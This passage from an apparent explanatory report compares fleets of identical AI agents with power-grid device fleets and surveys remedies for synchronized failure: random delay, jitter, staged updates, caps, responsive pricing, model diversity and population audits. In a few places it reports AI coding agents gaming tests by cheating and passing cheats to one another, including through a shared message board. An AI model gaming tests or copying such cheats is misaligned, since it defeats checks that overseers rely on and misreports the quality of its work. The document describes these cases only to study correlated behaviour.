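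Early choices also swayed people choosing songs in a similar 2006 experiment, but in 15 of 16 groups, later choices moved closer to what people preferred independently. The AI groups showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people listened to and downloaded the songs. More capable models were less easily swayed, but they didn't always correct early mistakes.

Testing copies separately would therefore miss the problem. An operator would have to run the whole population several times and compare the outcomes.

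In deployed systems, it is hard to tell how much of their behavior agents pick up from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of OpenAI agents in which cheating seems to have spread through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged a tendency they already had.

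### Whether Virginia's second wave was contagion

*Interaction Graphs for Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grids* (2019) defines a cascading failure in a power grid as a series of dependent outages that begins with a few initial ones. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) notes that a common cause can start such a series.

July 2026 fits this pattern in PJM's account, where the first disconnections raised the voltage and this caused the second wave. By the bridge test, the second wave was contagious if the second group would have stayed connected as long as the first group did. It probably would have, but this is unproven. Dominion's times put the waves 67 seconds apart, which is slow for a direct reaction to high voltage, although some protective equipment is designed to act after a delay.

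Even if PJM is right, the second wave only partly resembles cheating among AI agents. The data centers were responding to voltage rather than copying a method from one another, and they would have responded the same way whatever had raised it. Their owners could also reconnect them once conditions were normal. An agent that has seen a cheat, however, has learned a new method and may have concluded that using it is allowed, and both can carry over to the next task.

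### When likeness helps

Two people with identical loan applications should get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues note that inconsistent approvals reduce users' trust, and that engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat variation between runs as a liability. They score an agent's consistency on each task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Success in half the attempts scores 0, and success in 90% scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so consistency is valuable only alongside accuracy.

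Using identical copies can also make problems faster to fix. Germany took years to change the settings on its older solar inverters, mostly by sending out electricians. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, although a faulty update would spread just as quickly. Reid and colleagues list easier maintenance and more predictable behavior among the reasons organizations standardize on one model.

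When the shared behavior is good, variety can make things worse. In Vaid's experiments, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Replacing some of them with other models would have made the team more varied and probably less honest.

### A test for when the comparison applies

The comparison with device fleets holds when agents share a limited resource, act at nearly the same time, and cause harm that depends on their combined use of it. The faster the resource recovers, the closer together the actions must be. They must fall within seconds of each other for grid frequency, but the window can be hours for a transformer that heats up slowly and may be days for buyers in a stock market.

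Copies that choose roads or trade the same shares pass this test. So would copies that advise a bank's customers to withdraw their savings on the same afternoon, because the bank has limited cash on hand but could meet the same withdrawals if they were spread over a year.

Job screening fails the test because the rejections can be months apart. Coding agents that cheat also fail it, because each faulty program does damage on its own. Copies can still do serious harm in such cases, though load diversity is a poor guide to that harm. But timing can start to matter later. If copies write the same security flaw into thousands of programs over a year, the timing hardly matters until an attacker exploits all the programs on one day and every owner needs the same few repair specialists.

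## Applying load-diversity remedies to AI agents

Power engineers have several ways to stop devices from acting at the same time, or to limit the damage when they do. Most of these remedies can be adapted for AI agents that need the same limited resource at the same moment, such as agents that call one online service or sell the same shares. They help much less when copies make the same wrong decision at different times.

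The table shows how far people have tried each remedy. "In use" means that working systems rely on the remedy, though their operators have not always published results.

| Remedy | Outside AI | For AI agents | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay | In use | In use, with little testing | Software makers, AI providers |
| Dispersed thresholds | In use | Simulation only | Platforms, regulators |
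| Staged updates | In use | Proposed for group effects | AI providers |
| Caps and circuit breakers | Tested in the field | Call limits in use, trading caps in simulation only | Online services, exchanges |
| Responsive prices | Mostly simulation | Proposed | Owners of the scarce resource |
| Forecasts and reserves | Tested in the field | Proposed | Operators of the shared system |
| Several different models | In use | Laboratory and simulation | Customers, regulators |
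| Population audits | In use | Laboratory and simulation | AI providers, regulators |

### Random delay

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require British car chargers, by default, to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their charging rate. The charger draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while the charger is providing a response service to the grid. Chargers must also be able to wait up to 30 minutes, in case ten proves too short. OPSS, the government's product safety office, enforces the rules.

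The delay slows the rise in demand but may not lower the peak. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW all started at midnight, demand would jump by 700 MW. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it would grow by about 1.2 MW per second, which power stations can follow much more easily. But if each car needed 5 kWh, it would charge for about 43 minutes, so by ten past midnight all 100,000 would be charging at once. A random delay lowers the peak only if it can last longer than the action.

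Requests to an online service usually take seconds, so they are much easier to spread out. If 10,000 agents all call a service at 9:00, it receives 10,000 calls at once. If each agent waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the service receives about 17 calls a second on average and about 30 in the busiest second. This delays each call by five minutes on average.

Failed calls can synchronize the agents again. Suppose the service can accept 1,000 calls per second and all 10,000 agents call at exactly 9:00. It rejects 9,000 of the calls, and if those agents all wait the same length of time before retrying, they will call at the same moment again.

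| Wait before calling again | Total calls | Last agent served after |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 seconds | 55,000 | 18 seconds |
| 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on | 55,000 | 511 seconds |
| Random, up to 20 seconds | 19,000 | 20 seconds |

Exponential backoff, which lengthens the wait after every failure, gives an overloaded service time to recover. But if all the agents lengthen their waits in the same way, they still retry at the same time. Jitter, which adds randomness to each agent's wait, spreads out the retries.

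The table leaves out the harm that rejected calls often do. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested software that switches to a second AI provider when the first one fails. The second provider accepted a few requests and rejected the rest, which were all retried exactly two seconds later. These waves of retries kept the provider's rate limit from resetting. Exponential backoff with jitter solved the problem.

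Jitter cannot make up for missing capacity. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, includes a simulation in which 100 requests switch to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. The last requests will wait at least six minutes, however well the software spreads them out.

The best field evidence comes from ordinary computing. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, reports that customers' servers often sent their regular requests in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. When Amazon's engineers worked with customers to spread these requests out, the same work needed less server capacity.

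Some AI coding agents already stagger their scheduled tasks. Anthropic shifts task times in Claude Code so that the tasks do not all call its service at the same moment. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes a random delay of under two minutes in another coding agent. Neither company reports in its documentation how much the delays reduce peak load.

The delay should come from ordinary software outside the model, because language models are poor at choosing random numbers. The software also has to give each copy a different number and make that copy wait.

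The number can stay the same from one run to the next. In Anthropic's desktop app, each scheduled task keeps the same delay every time it runs. Amazon also uses fixed delays for scheduled work, because any remaining overload then follows a regular pattern and its cause is easier to find.

Random delay is hardest to introduce where agents gain by acting first. A trading agent that waits ten minutes while others sell may get a worse price, so its owner has reason to switch the delay off. An exchange or regulator would have to require the delay for everyone.

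### Dispersed thresholds and gradual responses

Germany gave many older solar inverters different cut-off frequencies and set others to reduce their output gradually. An investment platform could likewise give its agents different loss limits, or have each agent sell a little more as the price falls further.

Varying the thresholds works best when each response weakens the signal that caused it. As inverters switch off, the surplus of power shrinks, so inverters with higher cut-offs can stay on. When AI agents sell, however, they strengthen the signal, because each sale lowers the price toward the next agent's limit.

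Suppose sales by all the agents together would lower a share price by 2 percentage points. If their loss limits are spread evenly over a range, then within that range

loop gain = effect of everyone selling ÷ width of the range

With limits between 8% and 12%, the loop gain is 2/4, or 0.5, so each round of selling is half as large as the one before. With limits between 9.5% and 10.5%, the gain is 2, and a fall that reaches the range will trigger the whole fleet. Small differences in settings may therefore do almost nothing to keep the agents from all selling together.

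A wide range of limits has a drawback too. If every limit were 10%, news that lowered the price by 9% would trigger no selling. With limits from 8% to 12%, the same news would cause some agents to sell, and their sales would bring the total fall to 10%. But the sales arrive gradually, which gives buyers time to step in. In Kohli's simulation, where the effect of sales on prices fades over time, dispersed settings roughly halved the worst market-wide falls.

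A platform or regulator would have to assign the settings, since customers left to choose may all keep the default. Clients with the same tolerance for risk would then sell at different prices, which some might consider unfair. The method also does little for decisions with no useful middle ground, such as whether to hire someone.

### Staged updates

All copies of a model can change their behavior at once if the provider replaces the model, its standing instructions or a shared data source. In a staged update, a small group of copies gets the change first, and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong.

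A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shows what can happen when an update is not released in stages. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a new configuration file for its software on Windows computers, and computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024). By July 29, about 99% of installations of the affected type were online again.

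CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the file format, which had 21 fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because they, like the tests, allowed any value in the last field, so the program never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing value.

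CrowdStrike already released new software versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release these configuration files in stages. An AI provider would leave the same gap if it introduced each new model gradually but sent new instructions to every copy at once.

After the crash, CrowdStrike began sending updates to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups with a waiting period between them, and gave customers more control. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

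Releasing an update in stages reveals rare faults only if the early groups are large enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 10,000, a provider needs to observe about 30,000 actions. Waiting for that many can be harmful when the update is urgent, as security updates often are.

A small group may also behave well when the whole fleet would not. Suppose a new trading model would have a loop gain of 0.8 if every agent used it. If only 1% of agents used it, the gain would be about 0.008, and they would make a fall in price less than 1% larger. If all of them used it, they would make it five times as large. The provider would have to measure how the first agents react to prices and use that to calculate what a full fleet would do.

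Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing that gradually increases exposure to possible harm. Staged releases are common for software, but there is little evidence on how well they reveal the group behavior of AI agents.

### Caps and circuit breakers

A cap limits what agents can do together, however alike they are. Grid operators disconnect customers when supply falls far short of demand, and stock exchanges halt trading after large price drops. For AI agents, the simplest cap is a limit on how many requests a service accepts.

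A limit works better when a scheduler also queues the requests. *HiveMind* (2026) ran simulated coding agents against a mock AI service, where an agent's session ended at the first error it could not recover from. With ten or more agents, 72% to 100% failed without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% when a central scheduler queued their requests. The scheduled runs took longer, partly because most of the uncoordinated agents had failed early.

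Retries need their own cap because they can multiply. The Amazon Builders' Library gives the example of a request that passes through five layers of software, each of which tries three times. If the database at the bottom is failing, one request can become 243 (3⁵) attempts to reach it.

Amazon limits retries by giving each program a small allowance. When the allowance runs out, the program can retry only at a fixed slow rate. Amazon added this limit to its standard software tools in 2016. It is wary of circuit breakers that stop all calls to a failing service, because the sudden change is hard to test and can delay recovery.

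Capping the combined trading of agents from many companies is harder, because no company sees the total. Kohli proposes that each platform add up its clients' trades and that the platforms combine the sums under encryption. Adding a little random noise to the result would hide each client's trades.

In the simulation with 10 million clients, this noise did not affect the cap. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. The cap still reduced the worst falls, but it also blocked a lot of ordinary trading.

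Someone also has to decide whose requests or trades go first. A cap only postpones these actions, so the backlog can return when the cap lifts, as the portfolio insurers' selling did in 1987.

### Prices that rise with demand

Raising prices as demand rises can lead some agents to wait without anyone having to choose which ones. In simulations of car charging, prices that responded to demand removed most of the new peak. An AI service could charge more when it is busy, so that an agent summarizing last month's invoices would wait for a lower price, leaving capacity for one willing to pay more to handle an emergency.

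The service has to raise an hour's price before agents crowd into that hour. If it sets each hour's price from the previous day's demand, the agents may all change hours every day, like the cars that followed the previous day's electricity prices.

Limiting how many agents may switch reduces these swings. Suppose 10,000 jobs all run at 9:00 but could run at 10:00 instead, and the busier hour costs more. Each day, software outside the models lets a random fifth of the jobs in the more expensive hour move to the other hour. The number of jobs at 9:00 falls from 10,000 to 8,000, then to 6,400, 5,120 and 4,096. After that, the busier hour never has more than about 5,900 jobs, and it settles at around 5,600. The random draw keeps the agents from all reacting to the price at once.

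Higher prices favor customers who can afford them, and some important work is poorly funded. Prices also don't correct false information, and copies that overestimate how urgent their work is would all pay to go first.

### Forecasts and reserves

Britain's grid operator prepares for television pickups by forecasting them and arranging generation it can call on quickly. Operators of AI agents can similarly prepare without changing how the agents behave, by keeping spare computing capacity for a predictable rush or adding staff to review agents' decisions on a busy day.

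A reserve has to cover the error in the forecast, and estimating that error takes a record of past surges. A new service has no such record. People's tea-drinking habits change slowly, but a new model can change the whole fleet's behavior overnight and may make the old record useless.

Operators can rebuild part of the record by giving a new model the situations that caused earlier surges and comparing its responses with the old model's. This will miss triggers that nobody has encountered yet.

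A backup also has to be large enough for everyone who plans to use it. If 50 companies choose the same second AI provider in case their first one fails, its spare capacity may be enough for any one of them but not for all 50. A grid operator adds up such needs across the whole network, but no one does this for companies that buy AI services separately.

### Several models instead of one

Using different models is the closest equivalent to mixing households with different habits. How much this helps depends on how differently the models fail, and models with different names can fail in very similar ways.

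Engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the majority answer wins. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two programs will fail together on about three inputs in a million. But if the programs share a mistake that affects one input in 10,000, the majority will be wrong at least that often, which is more than 30 times the rate for independent failures.

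*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some safety-critical systems, including the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, already compared the results of two separate programs. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

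Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs from different universities. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicted, but not that it was useless.

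In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding systems running 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

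Changing the coding system made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

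All the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex passed every test, so copies of Codex would have done better than a mixture of systems. A customer could not have known this without extensive testing.

AI models that judge or forecast also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

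Choosing models from different companies is an unreliable way to get models that behave differently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a better method, which used the similarity of 38 models' outputs to predict which models would fail together. Groups of models chosen for their differences gave more correct answers by majority vote.

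Using models from several providers helps most when one provider fails or has a fault the others don't share. It helps little if every model receives the same false report or follows the same risk rule. Testing and maintaining several models also costs more, and a customer may have to accept a weaker model to get variety.

### Measuring the whole population

Developers usually test AI models one at a time, but Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. A population audit measures the combined behavior of many agents. Similarly, power engineers simulated Europe's solar inverters as one fleet.

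An auditor can detect small correlations between copies much faster by tracking the average action of all the copies than by comparing pairs. Suppose an auditor records the average action of 1,000 copies on 64 occasions. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation of that average is about 3% of a single copy's. If the correlation between copies is only 0.01, it rises to about 10%, and 64 occasions are enough to detect the increase. Detecting the same correlation from a single pair would take about 40,000 observations.

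Agreement is harmless when every copy is right, so an auditor has to separate correct responses from shared errors. Ross and colleagues did this for AI traders by comparing only the part of each action that did not correct the price.

Auditors also have to avoid counting similar answers as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* examined repeated comparisons in which ten AI judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. The difference was significant in 79% of comparisons when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation. Auditors therefore can't make up for testing too few situations by adding more copies.

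Those situations should include rare ones, such as a sudden fall in prices, a false news report or the failure of a major service, because a fleet that looks uncorrelated on ordinary days can still act in unison during one. If agents affect the signal they all read, the auditor also has to run them together.

Monitoring can continue after agents start work. Kohli proposes estimating the loop gain from public or combined figures on how much the agents sell after prices fall and how much their selling lowers prices. If a 1% fall leads them to sell a tenth of a day's trading volume, and sales of that size lower prices by another 0.3%, the loop gain is 0.3. In the simulated markets, this estimate added little to forecasts based on the size of the agents' trades, probably because the loop gains were low, but it could matter more in a market closer to a runaway fall.

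An AI provider could audit copies of its own model before release, but it would need its customers' help to learn what the agents do with the customers' money or equipment. Only a regulator or a shared industry body could combine the results across providers.
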